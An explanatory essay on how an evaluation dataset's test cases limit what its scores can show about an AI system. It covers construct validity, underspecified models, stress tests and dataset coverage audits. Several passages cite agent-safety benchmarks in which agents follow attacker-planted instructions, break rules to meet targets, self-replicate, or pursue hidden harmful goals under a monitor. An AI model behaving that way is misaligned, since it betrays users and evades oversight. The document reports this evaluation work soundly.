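# How the test cases in an evaluation dataset limit what can be measured about an AI system

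## What a test score can and cannot show

An evaluation dataset is a collection of test cases for scoring an AI system. Developers use the scores to decide whether a new version is ready for release, and buyers and regulators use them to judge the system. Each test case, or item, pairs an input with a rule for scoring the response. The input may be a single question, a whole conversation, or a task such as repairing a program. A metric is the formula that turns the scored responses into a number, such as the percentage of correct answers.

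People usually want a test score to tell them about some wider property of the system. A railway company may want to know whether its assistant stays correct when passengers phrase a request in unexpected ways, which is part of robustness. It may also want to know whether the assistant keeps track of what a passenger wrote six messages ago, which is part of coherence, or notices when a question has two reasonable readings. A score can reflect such a property only if the dataset contains items that test it. An assistant that scores well on clear, one-off questions may do much worse in a long conversation.

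### A benchmark with fifty items

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that a research community has adopted as its shared way of comparing methods. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) presents a small benchmark built from 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. In one problem, a fluid flows over a flat plate at a given speed, and the system must calculate the size of the disturbances that first develop just above the surface. The scoring rule compares the system's number with a reference answer, and the metric is the percentage of problems solved. With web access, the best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of the 50, or 98%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27, or 54%.

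Chandra and colleagues measured the 98% score on problems they chose not to make deliberately tricky. Each system worked alone from a single prompt, whereas a physicist would normally look at the output and ask for changes. They did not test whether a system could choose a question worth calculating. After the runs, the team found that two prompts did not fully specify the conventions for the answer, so they changed the answer key to accept the conventions the systems had picked. That was fair to the systems, but the score therefore doesn't show whether a system would notice a missing convention and ask about it.

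Psychologists call a trait such as intelligence a construct, meaning a theoretical quantity that cannot be measured directly, as height can. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the term to the capabilities of language models. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence for the property it is supposed to measure. Content validity is the part of construct validity that concerns whether the items represent every important aspect of that property. The 50 problems have fair content validity for the claim that a system can carry out well-posed calculations in theoretical physics, though they are spread unevenly across fields. Seven concern quantum field theory and two concern particle physics, partly because the organisers invited experts they knew. The problems have lower content validity for the claim that a system can do physics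 research, because they leave out whole stages of that work.

*Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) explains content validity with the Beck Depression Inventory, a multiple-choice questionnaire from the 1960s. A 1982 review found that the questionnaire covered six of the nine diagnostic criteria for depression well and two only partially, and left out agitation. Two patients who differ only in how agitated they are will give the same answers and get the same total, and no other way of scoring those answers will tell them apart.

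### Why identical responses give identical scores

The questionnaire example generalises to every evaluation dataset. Let the items be x₁, …, xₙ, and write f(xᵢ) for the response of system f to item xᵢ. A metric M takes the list of responses, together with the answer key, and returns a number:

M(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)).

Now let another system g respond alike to every item, so that f(xᵢ) = g(xᵢ) for each i. The metric then receives the same list twice, and it has to return the same number twice. Nothing here depends on the choice of M, so the conclusion holds for accuracy and for any formula that someone may invent next year. Yet f and g can differ as much as you like on inputs outside the list. If the property of interest lies in those other inputs, and f has it while g lacks it, every metric gives the wrong verdict on at least one of them. A better metric cannot help, because the responses never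 contained the information. (For systems that respond with some randomness, read "the same probability of each response" for "the same response". Two runs may then differ by luck, but no metric can separate the systems reliably.)

Suppose the railway company is choosing between two assistants, A and B, and tests them on 100 clear, single-turn questions about fares and refunds. The assistants give identically worded answers to every question and get 90 right. If the company replaced accuracy with a politeness rating, or gave double weight to errors that cost money, A and B would still get equal scores.

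The company then writes reworded versions of the original 100 questions and 50 conversations in which an early detail matters later. For example, a passenger mentions a bicycle in the first message and asks in the fifth which train to take. It also adds 50 ambiguous questions such as "Can I change my ticket on the day?", where "the day" could be the day of purchase or the day of travel. A correct response to these covers both readings or asks which one the passenger means.

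| Items | A: correct | B: correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100 clear single questions | 90 | 90 |
| The same 100 questions, reworded | 88 | 61 |
| 50 conversations with an early detail that matters later | 43 | 19 |
| 50 ambiguous questions | 38 | 6 |

The top row alone gives the company no basis for choosing between A and B. Ten thousand more clear single questions would pin down the 90% more precisely, but if A and B score the same on those too, they remain tied. A few dozen items of another kind are enough to break the tie. Even the full table does not cover combinations. For example, none of the four rows contains an ambiguous question that arrives late in a conversation, and A's results on the separate rows do not show how it would respond to one.

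Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Accuracy*, state the argument as a theorem and add the converse. For a given set of candidate systems and a given property, the observed responses determine the property if and only if any two candidates that differ in the property also differ in at least one observed response. If some pair breaks this condition, any estimate based on the responses gives both systems the same value and is wrong about at least one. If no pair breaks it, all candidates with the same responses have the same value of the property, so the evaluator can infer that value from the responses.

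Luo and colleagues imagine seven systems that solve small logic problems by answering true, false or unknown. The ideal system changes its answer when, and only when, an edit to the problem changes the correct answer. The other six fall short in different ways. One never changes its answer, for example, and another changes it after any edit. All seven respond identically to the unedited problems, so accuracy there cannot distinguish the ideal system from the rest. When the test includes edits that change the correct answer, three of the six still look the same as the ideal one. Adding harmless edits, which leave the correct answer unchanged, reduces that to two. Detecting those two requires a second way of collecting answers and a reshuffling of the answer labels. The contrast between items mattered far more than their number. The full design has 36 kinds of observation for each problem,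 but the smallest design that could identify the ideal system needed only two: one edit that changes the answer and one harmless edit, each with the right way of collecting the response.

Two small language models from 2024 answered 62% of the unedited problems correctly. The share fell to 32% when they also had to change their answer after edits that required it and keep it after edits that did not. This stricter figure could not exceed 62%, since it requires the original answer to be right as well, but accuracy alone did not show where between 0 and 62% it would fall.

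Two models can get the same score on a test while answering its questions differently. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compared language models on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions from 14 disciplines. Pairs of models with accuracy above 60% gave different answers to between 16% and 38% of the questions. Comparing the answers question by question recovers this information, which accuracy scores leave out. If two models give the same answer to every question, only new questions can distinguish them.

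### Models that tie on one test and part on another

A and B are hypothetical, but D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) produced real systems much like them in image recognition, medical prediction and language, as described in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained the same model repeatedly, varying only choices that should not matter, such as the random seed, a number that fixes the random starting point of training. They confirmed that the copies scored similarly on held-out data, which is the same kind of data as the training data but is not used in training. Then they ran stress tests, which are evaluations on inputs designed to probe one particular behaviour.

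In one case study, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed. On the ordinary ImageNet test images, they averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, so they effectively tied. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images was little guide to its accuracy on the pixelated ones, so choosing the top scorer on the ordinary test would not reliably have found the copy that handled pixelation best.

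The spread depended on the stress test. It was only 0.3 points when the team altered brightness. Using a larger model with far more training data narrowed the spread on pixelated images to 0.8 points but widened it on images with altered contrast, from 0.8 to 1.9. Even on the ordinary test, two ResNet copies disagreed on about 16% of the images. The study therefore shows that copies with equal scores can behave differently, which is slightly weaker than the strict case of A and B.

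McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. They were also tested on sentence pairs with the subject and object swapped. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

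Both studies used models that are now old and small, but newer models show the same pattern, at least those that control robots. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) compared several such models on a benchmark of ten tasks in which a robot arm picks up a named object. In six of the tasks, the object is in the same place in all 50 standard starting positions. Two models, X-VLA and π0.5, succeeded from 97.8% and 98.2% of the standard positions. When the researchers moved the object by 4 to 12 centimetres, X-VLA succeeded 22.1% of the time and π0.5 succeeded 89.5% of the time. To exclude unfair placements, they kept only those where a third model succeeded at least three times in four. A fresh set of placements, filtered by the same third model, gave almost the same difference. X-VLA and π0.5 have different designs, so this is not evidence about random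 seeds, but it does show that two models can score almost the same on a set of test cases and differ by 67 points on cases just outside it.

### Stating an expectation that a test could refute

A held-out score leaves much of a system's behaviour untested, so an evaluator has to say in advance what else the system should do. D'Amour and colleagues, borrowing a term from earlier work, call an explicit statement of expected behaviour a "contract" if a test could show it to be false. An ordinary held-out test already checks one contract, that average performance will stay at this level on further data of the same kind. A contract has to be more specific than "The assistant is robust". For example, "The assistant gives the same refund rule when a passenger rewords the question" qualifies because a single pair of responses can show it to be false.

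They describe three kinds of stress test for checking such statements. A stratified test divides an existing dataset into groups and compares the scores. It requires no new items, only group labels and enough items in each group. In a study of ten copies of a model that classifies skin conditions, they split the test images by the patient's skin type, but one type had just 109 images, too few for a reliable score. Stratifying also cannot test a kind of input that the dataset lacks. The railway company's 100 clear questions include no conversations, so sorting them into groups cannot show how the system handles one.

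A shifted test measures whether average performance holds up on a dataset that differs from the training data in some specific way. Examples include the pixelated photographs and a set of retinal images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. The method's weakness is that averages can hide changes in individual answers. Suppose an assistant gets 90 of 100 questions right both before and after they are reworded. It may have responded the same way both times, or it may have got ten questions newly wrong and ten others newly right, which would mean that rewording changed the outcome for 20 of the 100 questions.

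A contrastive test detects this because it compares responses within a matched set, a group of items that differ in one controlled respect, so the evaluator can attribute a difference in responses to that respect. D'Amour and colleagues gave language models sentences such as "a doctor is walking" and asked how similar each was to the same sentence with "a woman" or "a man" as the subject. The difference between the two similarity scores showed which gender the model associated with the job. Across 100 copies of the model with nearly equal results on the standard test, the correlation between those associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. This comparison required matched sentences. An evaluator therefore has to plan for matched sets while writing the items, because unrelated questions cannot be made into matched sets afterwards. Metrics for paraphrases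 also depend on matched sets.

### Claims about general ability

Stress tests widen a dataset, but Raji and colleagues argue that no amount of widening would produce a test of general ability. They compare a dataset meant to test general ability to a museum in a Sesame Street picture book that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. The museum's rooms are an odd assortment, and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. A dataset, they argue, is likewise specific and finite, and it comes from a particular place and time. In one analysis they cite, 45% of the images in ImageNet came from the United States and about 1% from China. The developers of GLUE, a benchmark of general language understanding, asked colleagues for ideas, received about 30 and narrowed them down partly on practical grounds such as licensing. They did not base the choice on a theory of what language understanding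 consists of. Adding more test cases does not fix this, because there is no list of everything a general test should cover.

I find the argument persuasive against the word "general", and much weaker against benchmarks as such.

Raji and colleagues recommend benchmarks for concrete, well-scoped tasks. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) develops the same point by arguing that the strength of a score as evidence depends on how far the claim goes beyond what was tested. A high score on International Mathematical Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that a system can solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, since the two call on overlapping techniques. The same score is poor evidence that the system reasons as well as a human expert, because human reasoning also includes common sense and adaptability, which olympiad problems hardly test. A benchmark can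 support a claim about a stated domain if its items represent that domain.

*Quantifying construct validity* offers some support for broader claims, based on how scores correlate across many benchmarks. If scores on two mathematics benchmarks correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a geography quiz, that is some evidence that both measure a mathematical ability. If every score correlates equally with every other, there is no such evidence. Raji and colleagues' museum analogy does not account for this kind of evidence, but the evidence is still limited by the test items. If none of the benchmarks contains an ambiguous question, their correlations cannot show how systems deal with ambiguity.

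### What assumptions can add, and what they cost

The argument from identical responses shows that the responses alone cannot settle what a system does elsewhere, but evaluators rarely have only the responses to go on. The railway company might assume that any assistant which answers a clear question correctly will also answer a rewording of it. That assumption rules out B, and the 90% then carries over to reworded questions. In the terms of Luo and colleagues' theorem, the assumption shrinks the set of candidates until the existing items are enough to tell them apart. But B is the kind of assistant the company is worried about, so the company needs some reason to rule it out, such as a trial with a sample of reworded questions or a record of how earlier versions behaved.

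*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) states that a measurement together with assumptions implies an inference. Even using a score to estimate expected performance on more items of the same kind requires assumptions. It is sufficient that the test items are independent of the system, randomly sampled from one population, and numerous. Applying the score to other datasets, or to a task in the abstract such as "image classification", requires further assumptions. Each assumption needs evidence, and the conclusion is only as well supported as the weakest assumption.

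There is good evidence that a ranking of models on ImageNet carries over to similar image tasks, but little evidence that their accuracy percentages do. In 2019, Recht and colleagues collected new images using ImageNet's original procedure and tested well-known models on them. Accuracy fell by about 11% to 14%, but the models stayed in the same order. Studies with other image collections found much the same.

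That finding does not necessarily hold in other fields. In robot tests by Ide and colleagues, the model X-VLA beat SmolVLA by 97.8% to 94.3% on the standard starting positions, but SmolVLA won by 36.9% to 22.1% when the objects were moved.

Medical exams raise the same problem in a more serious setting. Examiners have refined them over decades by watching how human candidates perform, and researchers have compared doctors' scores with their later professional success. Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume that the exams serve the same purpose for language models. They propose testing this by matching the written cases in an exam benchmark to similar patients in hospital records, then checking whether a model's accuracy on the written cases predicts its accuracy on the matched patients.

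## Stating the property and auditing what a dataset covers

To audit a dataset, an evaluator first states a claim that its items could refute, like the contracts that D'Amour and colleagues describe. The claim should specify the inputs it covers, what the system should do with them, and what the evaluator will compare the response with. The evaluator then counts the items that could refute the claim. Both steps are possible before running any tests or paying for a dataset.

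### Writing the property as a claim

Many benchmarks set out to measure a property that has no agreed definition. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 78.2% defined what they measured. It classed 47.8% of those definitions as contested, meaning that the term has several competing definitions or no clear one, as with "harmlessness".

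The team looked for benchmarks in 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, a language model screened out most of those, and 29 experts read the remaining 522 and kept 445. Most papers had one main reviewer. When a second person reviewed 46 of them, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages are approximate.

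A contested term does less harm when the builders of a benchmark state which meaning they chose. Bean and colleagues also advise them to list what the definition leaves out and to measure each component separately. Different components of a term such as "safe" can rank the same models in opposite orders. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, compared language models working as agents, which take actions through software tools. In the InjecAgent test, the material an agent reads contains instructions planted by an attacker. Llama 4 Maverick followed them in 42% of 50 cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. In ODCV-Bench, the agent has a performance target that conflicts with legal or ethical rules. Gemini broke the rules in 45% of runs and Llama in 16%. The two models' 95% confidence intervals do not overlap on either test, so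 which model is safer depends on the behaviour being measured.

The railway company has the same problem with "robust", "coherent" and "handles ambiguity". "Robust" needs at least two claims, because a passenger who words a question oddly poses a different problem from one who wants to trick the assistant. For the first, the company might write, "When a passenger asks about a refund in different words, the assistant gives the same correct rule as it gives for the standard wording." For the second, it might write, "A passenger who keeps trying for ten messages cannot get the assistant to promise a refund that the rules forbid." The second claim includes a limit of ten messages because nearly any system might give way to someone with unlimited time.

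For coherence, the company could write: "When the answer depends on a detail from an earlier message, the assistant uses that detail as reliably as when it appears in the question itself." The comparison is there because an assistant may recommend the wrong train for two reasons. It may fail to use the earlier mention of the bicycle, or it may lack information about which trains take bicycles. Only the first is a failure of coherence.

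The claim about ambiguity also has two halves: "When a question has two readings with different answers, the assistant covers both or asks which one the passenger means. When the question has one reading, it answers directly." Without the second half, an assistant that always asked for clarification would satisfy the claim.

A single bad response refutes any of these claims as written, so few systems would satisfy them. A more practical claim includes a rate, such as that the assistant gives the same correct rule for at least 95% of reworded questions. The company should choose the rate before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to choose whatever rate its preferred assistant reached.

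### The least the data must contain

The table lists the minimum arrangement of items needed to support each claim, along with data that is easy to mistake for that arrangement.

| Property | Claim to test | Least the data must contain | Similar data that cannot test the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to rewording | Same correct rule in different words | Matched sets: a question, a rewording with the same meaning, and an edit that changes the correct answer | Informally worded questions with no original to compare them with |
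| Robustness to attack | No forbidden promise within ten messages | An attack process: a person or program that tries, reads the response and tries again, within a stated limit | A fixed list of tricks that worked on an older system |
| Coherence | Early details still count later | Dependent turns: conversations whose last question needs an earlier message, plus the same question with the detail beside it | Long conversations whose last question stands alone |
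| Ambiguity handling | Asks or covers both readings when needed, and only then | Ambiguous items, each paired with a clear version | Ambiguous items alone |

The first row includes an edit that changes the correct answer, to catch a system that never changes its response, like one of those Luo and colleagues imagined. If "I bought my ticket yesterday" becomes "I bought my ticket last year" and a different refund rule applies, the response should change too.

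A fixed list of attacks is still worth running, because one success refutes the claim and shows that the assistant is weak. But if every attack fails, the company has learned little about how the assistant would handle a passenger who adjusts to its replies.

Items can also be a poor test of the claimed property if they require an extra skill. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks require responses in a structured format, such as JSON, which can be hard for a model to produce. An assistant might know the refund rule but be marked wrong for a missing bracket. They suggest testing the formatting skill separately, or allowing retries, to distinguish formatting errors from wrong answers.

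### Auditing a dataset of 1,000 items

Suppose a supplier offers the railway company a customer-service dataset of 1,000 items. According to the brochure, it includes 140 multi-turn conversations, 180 informally worded questions and a set of ambiguous ones. An assistant the company is considering scored 93% on the dataset.

The company starts by listing the kinds of input that its claims mention. Its tags record whether an item has one message or several, whether the last message depends on an earlier one, and whether the question is clear, ambiguous or underspecified (missing information needed for a correct response). They also record whether the item has a matched partner and whether the passenger is attacking the system. The company writes a short rule for each tag, because people might otherwise interpret a tag such as "multi-turn" differently. The rule for dependence could be to delete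 the earlier messages and see whether the correct answer to the last one changes.

Two people then tag the same 100 items separately. Simple agreement is a poor check when a tag is rare, because two people who almost never use it will agree nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the two people agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each person marks 5 of the 100 items as ambiguous and they agree on 94 items overall. Chance agreement is 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. They both mark only 2 of the same items as ambiguous, so the company should rewrite the rule before anyone tags the other 900.

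With better rules, the count comes out like this:

| | One message | Several messages, last one stands alone | Several messages, last one depends on an earlier one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 812 | 126 | 14 |
| Ambiguous | 31 | 0: not measured | 0: not measured |
| Underspecified | 17 | 0: not measured | 0: not measured |

The brochure's 140 conversations are real, but only 14 can test coherence. The other 126 would have the same correct answers without the messages before the last one. The dataset has 62 items that are unclear or do not stand alone. An assistant that got all 62 wrong could still score 93.8%, so the reported 93% is compatible with complete failure at using earlier details, noticing ambiguity and asking for missing information.

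The table leaves out partners and attacks, which the company counts separately. Of the 180 informally worded questions, 22 have a partner in standard wording, so the dataset has 22 pairs for testing the effect of rewording. Six of the 31 ambiguous questions have a clear version. No item contains an attack. Whether 22 pairs or 14 conversations are enough depends on how small a difference the company needs to detect.

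An empty cell should appear in the final report as "not measured", because a chart that shows only the number of failures will show zero both for a cell with no items and for a cell with 200 correct responses. A manager who sees no failures under "attacks" could reasonably conclude that the assistant resisted them.

The company cannot fill every cell. Three kinds of conversation, three degrees of clarity, two states of matching and two kinds of passenger give 36 cells. Adding five topics and two languages would raise that to 360, and 1,000 items spread evenly would put fewer than three in each. So the company should fill the cells it makes claims about. If passengers often ask something ambiguous late in a conversation, and a wrong guess costs them money, the company should write a separate claim and items for that combination. Otherwise it can leave the cell empty and exclude that combination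 from what it says about the assistant.

Sampling can reduce the work of tagging a large dataset. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* mapped agent benchmarks onto lists of work activities and skills by tagging random batches of five examples, stopping when coverage grew by less than 0.1%. For most large benchmarks, this took about 300 examples. This method finds common kinds of input quickly but often misses rare ones. If 1 item in 1,000 is of a certain kind, a random sample of 300 from a very large dataset has a 74% chance of containing none. To establish that a cell is empty, an auditor has to search the whole dataset.

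### Why so many cells are empty

This is partly because builders often use the items they can get. In Bean and colleagues' review, 12.3% of benchmarks relied wholly on convenience sampling, which means taking items from datasets already available, and another 27.0% relied on it partly. Random sampling from a defined set of possible items played some part in 17.1%. More encouragingly, 55.2% made at least some use of targeted sampling, in which builders define the range of possible tasks and deliberately choose items from it. This is close to filling in the cells of an audit table before writing the items.

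Borrowed test items keep features that suited their original purpose. AIME, an American mathematics competition, does not allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that people can handle by hand. Bean and colleagues point out that scores on those problems would not predict how a model copes with larger numbers. Exams written for people also rarely include the same question in several phrasings, because a human candidate would notice, so benchmarks built from them tend to lack matched sets. Bean and colleagues advise benchmark builders to add variations of their inputs, since small changes in a prompt are known to affect language models' responses.

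The authors also argue that a small, well-sampled dataset can have higher construct validity than a large one, much as a few dozen items of a new kind were enough to separate assistants A and B.

### What audits of public benchmarks have found

The largest audit of this kind, *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025), compares benchmarks with the Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act. The Code, which is for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, lists 13 capabilities to assess, such as evading human oversight, and nine propensities, or behavioural tendencies, such as discriminatory bias. The audit used a language model to tag 194,955 questions from six benchmarks with every category that each question tested.

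The two largest categories were the tendency to hallucinate, which means presenting false or unsupported information as fact, and lack of performance reliability. On average across the six benchmarks, they accounted for 61.6% and 31.2% of the questions relevant to the Code. These shares overlap because one question can belong to several categories. The entire collection had five questions on autonomy and none on evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research.

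The numbers support only the conclusion that a developer could not meet the Code's requirements with these six benchmarks alone. Developers may still test for evading oversight because, as Prandi and colleagues acknowledge, they also commission specialised tests that are often confidential. Prandi and colleagues chose from the benchmarks that five large developers cite in public documents, and added Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions. They left out coding and mathematics tests, which they considered less relevant to safety. They also left out SecureBio, a biosecurity test that both OpenAI and Anthropic had used, and then counted only 17 questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

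Li and colleagues searched for safety benchmarks for agents published between April 2023 and March 2026 and found 40, six of which mainly targeted autonomy and control. RepliBench, from 2025, contains 86 tasks on self-replication. In SHADE-Arena, from the same year, agents are told to pursue a hidden harmful goal while a monitor watches. Tests for these behaviours therefore existed by the time of the audit or soon after, in specialised benchmarks outside the six that were audited.

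The same survey also found that robustness and reliability was the only one of its ten risk categories that no benchmark had as its main target, though seven covered it in part. No benchmark set out to test whether an agent behaves consistently when the same situation is worded differently, or whether an early error grows as the agent carries out a plan. Li and colleagues recommend at least five paraphrases of each test case.

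### The list of categories decides which gaps can appear

That zero depends on how the survey classifies risks. It puts resistance to planted instructions in a separate category, prompt injection, which was the main target of five benchmarks. The railway company counts resistance to attack as part of robustness, so by its definition the total is at least five. The survey also excluded general tests of language models and tests of agents' abilities, some of which may include reworded items. The survey does show that, up to March 2026, agent safety had no dedicated benchmark for consistency under harmless changes.

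A list can also be incomplete. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches 29 benchmarks to O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of 923 occupations and 18,797 work tasks. A language model tagged each benchmark prompt with the work tasks it resembled, and Mercor counted a work task as covered if it had at least five prompts. By that standard, the benchmarks covered 924 tasks, or 4.9%, and 208 occupations had at least one covered task. Mercor combined these counts with a language model's estimates of how long workers spend on each task, and concluded that 90% of American working hours go to tasks with little or no coverage.

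Coverage is very uneven. The benchmarks cover 29 of 36 computer and mathematical occupations but only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. Within law, they cover many of the tasks of lawyers but hardly any of those of legal secretaries or court clerks, although AI could affect both kinds of work to a similar degree. The total of 208 occupations also overstates coverage, since an occupation counts as covered if just one of its tasks is. Covered occupations have about four covered tasks each, while the average occupation in the catalogue has about 20 tasks.

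Mercor has a commercial interest in these gaps because it provides evaluations and training data to AI laboratories and other businesses. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026), its chief executive, announced that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, and wrote that every US occupation contains work on which nobody has yet evaluated models. A map with many empty tiles helps Mercor advertise its services, and its own benchmarks are among the 29.

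Several of Mercor's choices lower its coverage figures. It capped the number of benchmarks for each group of occupations, left out those on which leading models already score near the top, and required tests in which a model carries out a task instead of answering questions about it. Mercor discloses these choices, calls the results provisional and warns that an incomplete list must understate coverage by an amount that is hard to bound. The uneven pattern is better supported than the 90% figure, since *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* also reports a heavy concentration in software engineering. Mercor's selection affected the pattern too, though the cap on each group probably made software's lead look smaller than it is.

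The catalogue itself has gaps. *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports on a Stanford working paper in which researchers built task lists for six occupations from workers' accounts of their days. The interviews turned up 79 tasks that the official catalogue lacked. An audit based on the catalogue would have no row for those tasks, so it could not mark them as uncovered. The interviews were also incomplete, matching only 75% of the tasks in the catalogue. Where possible, an evaluator should draw up the list from two sources, such as the company's written policies and a sample of real passenger messages.

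### Looking for gaps inside the model

Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, take their list of concepts from a language model instead of writing one themselves. As a model processes text, it produces many numbers at each stage. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that translates those numbers into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features respond to a recognisable concept, such as football or legal language, and researchers can have another language model label each one.

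The method runs every item through the model and records which features become active. Let s(c, i) be the average activation of feature c per token in item i, a token being a word or part of a word. The coverage of c in benchmark b is

χ(b, c) = Σᵢ s(c, i) / average over all features c′ of Σᵢ s(c′, i),

where the sums run over all items in the benchmark. A value of 1 means that the feature is as active as the average feature, and 3 means three times as active. Averaging χ over several benchmarks gives the coverage of a whole collection. If the result is almost zero, the authors label the concept as missing.

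They tried this on ten benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, factual accuracy and social bias, using Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. A few features had far more coverage than average, and most had much less. The best-covered features included the start of a new conversation and English Premier League football. The least covered included references to the user's earlier messages and keeping professional boundaries when asked to role-play. Another 314 features, about 1%, were missing. A test of coherence would need references to earlier messages, so in this case the method revealed a gap that matters.

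But most low values do not matter. A set of arithmetic problems does not have to cover football. When a language model judged which of the Llama features were relevant to each benchmark, the share judged relevant ranged from 4.9% to 34.5%. Someone still has to decide which of the thousands of poorly covered concepts belong to the property, which means writing the list that the method was supposed to replace. The features are also a list, and it may be incomplete. If the autoencoder has no feature for "a question with two readings", the method cannot report that ambiguous questions are missing.

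The method also cannot find matched sets, because its score adds up activations across items and discards which items belong together. As a result, 22 pairs of rewordings could look the same as 44 unrelated questions on similar topics. The method is best used to suggest rows that nobody had thought to put in the audit table.

### Tagging errors and weak items

Most of these audits relied on a language model to assign tags, and its mistakes distort the counts of rare categories most. Suppose the railway company had used one to find ambiguous questions, and it caught 76% of the 31 real ones (about 24) and wrongly tagged 2% of the other 969 items (about 19). The audit would then report 43 ambiguous questions instead of 31, even though the model missed seven real ones, and almost half of those 43 would actually be clear.

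Prandi and colleagues checked their tagger against experts on 597 questions. Agreement was good, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. They argue that their counts of zero would hold despite a reasonable rate of error, and the tagger surely would not have missed every question in a category with hundreds. But those scores cover all the categories together, and the sample probably contained few or no questions about evading oversight on which to test the tagger. An auditor can test it on a rare category by writing a dozen questions of that kind, mixing them into the dataset and counting how many the tagger finds.

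Human tagging also has problems. In Li and colleagues' survey, the first author alone assigned the coverage categories, and three language models then checked them for mistakes. The models suggested no change to 99.1% of the entries. Li and colleagues warn that this figure probably overstates the table's reliability, because the models saw the existing tags before judging them. Having two people tag the entries separately, as in the railway example, would have been a stronger check.

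A correctly tagged question may still be a poor test of the property. In the audit against the EU Code, 9,502 questions counted towards processing several kinds of media, such as images and sound. Most of them only describe a diagram or picture in words, so a model that cannot process images could answer them. Another 813 questions counted towards misalignment with human intent, but these mostly test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. Over 36,000 questions counted towards reliability. The railway company would want to know whether a small change to the input alters the answer, but none of the six benchmarks systematically tests this.

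Li and colleagues found the same problem among agent benchmarks. Seven had memory as their main target. The six devoted to memory all test whether an attacker can corrupt what an agent has stored. None of the six tests what happens when an agent shortens a long record of its own work and drops an instruction such as "confirm before acting", which can happen without an attacker.

Someone therefore has to read the items, especially in cells with few items and in datasets that a program generated. That person also has to check the scoring rules. Suppose the railway company reads its 14 dependent conversations and finds that in five of them the rule accepts any reply naming a train that runs that day. An assistant that had forgotten the bicycle would pass all five, so only nine of the 14 conversations test coherence.

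## Test cases for rewording and changed conditions

The supplier's dataset has only 22 questions with a reworded partner, so the railway company will have to write more matched sets. To make each set, the writer takes one base item and makes some changes that should leave the correct response as it was, such as a rewording, and others that should alter it in a known way. Invariance tests compare responses across the first kind of change, and directional tests compare them across the second. A dataset needs both, because an assistant that ignores its input passes every invariance test.

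### Building a matched set

Suppose the company refunds Flexible tickets up to departure, minus a £10 fee, and never refunds Saver tickets. A passenger asks, "Can I get a refund on booking 4417?" The assistant looks up the booking and finds a Flexible ticket for the 14:10 tomorrow, so the correct response is yes, minus £10. A matched set around this item could look like this:

| Change | New test case | Correct response |
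|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "I can't travel after all. Do I get my money back for booking 4417?" | Yes, minus £10 |
| Typing errors | "Can I get a refudn on bokoing 4417?" | Yes, minus £10 |
| Reordered fields | The booking record lists the price before the ticket type | Yes, minus £10 |
| Brief tool fault | The booking system times out once, then works | Yes, minus £10 |
| Harmless edit | The record shows the 15:10 tomorrow | Yes, minus £10 |
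| Edit that changes the answer | The record shows a Saver ticket | No refund |
| Lasting tool fault | The booking system stays down | The assistant explains that it can't check the booking |

The harmless edit and the edit that changes the correct answer each alter one entry in the record. Testing with both edits distinguishes an assistant that uses the ticket type from one that changes its answer whenever the record changes.

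Evaluators should work out the correct response to each version of a test case separately, because a change that looks harmless can alter the meaning. Rewriting "6 December" as "06/12" makes the date ambiguous, because some people will read it as 12 June. A tool fault leaves the correct response unchanged only if the tool recovers. If the tool stays down, an assistant that gives the usual answer has made it up.

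Sometimes the test writer knows which direction a change should move the answer but not what the exact answer should be. For example, adding a second adult to a booking should never lower the total fare, so a lower total is an error even if nobody has worked out the right price.

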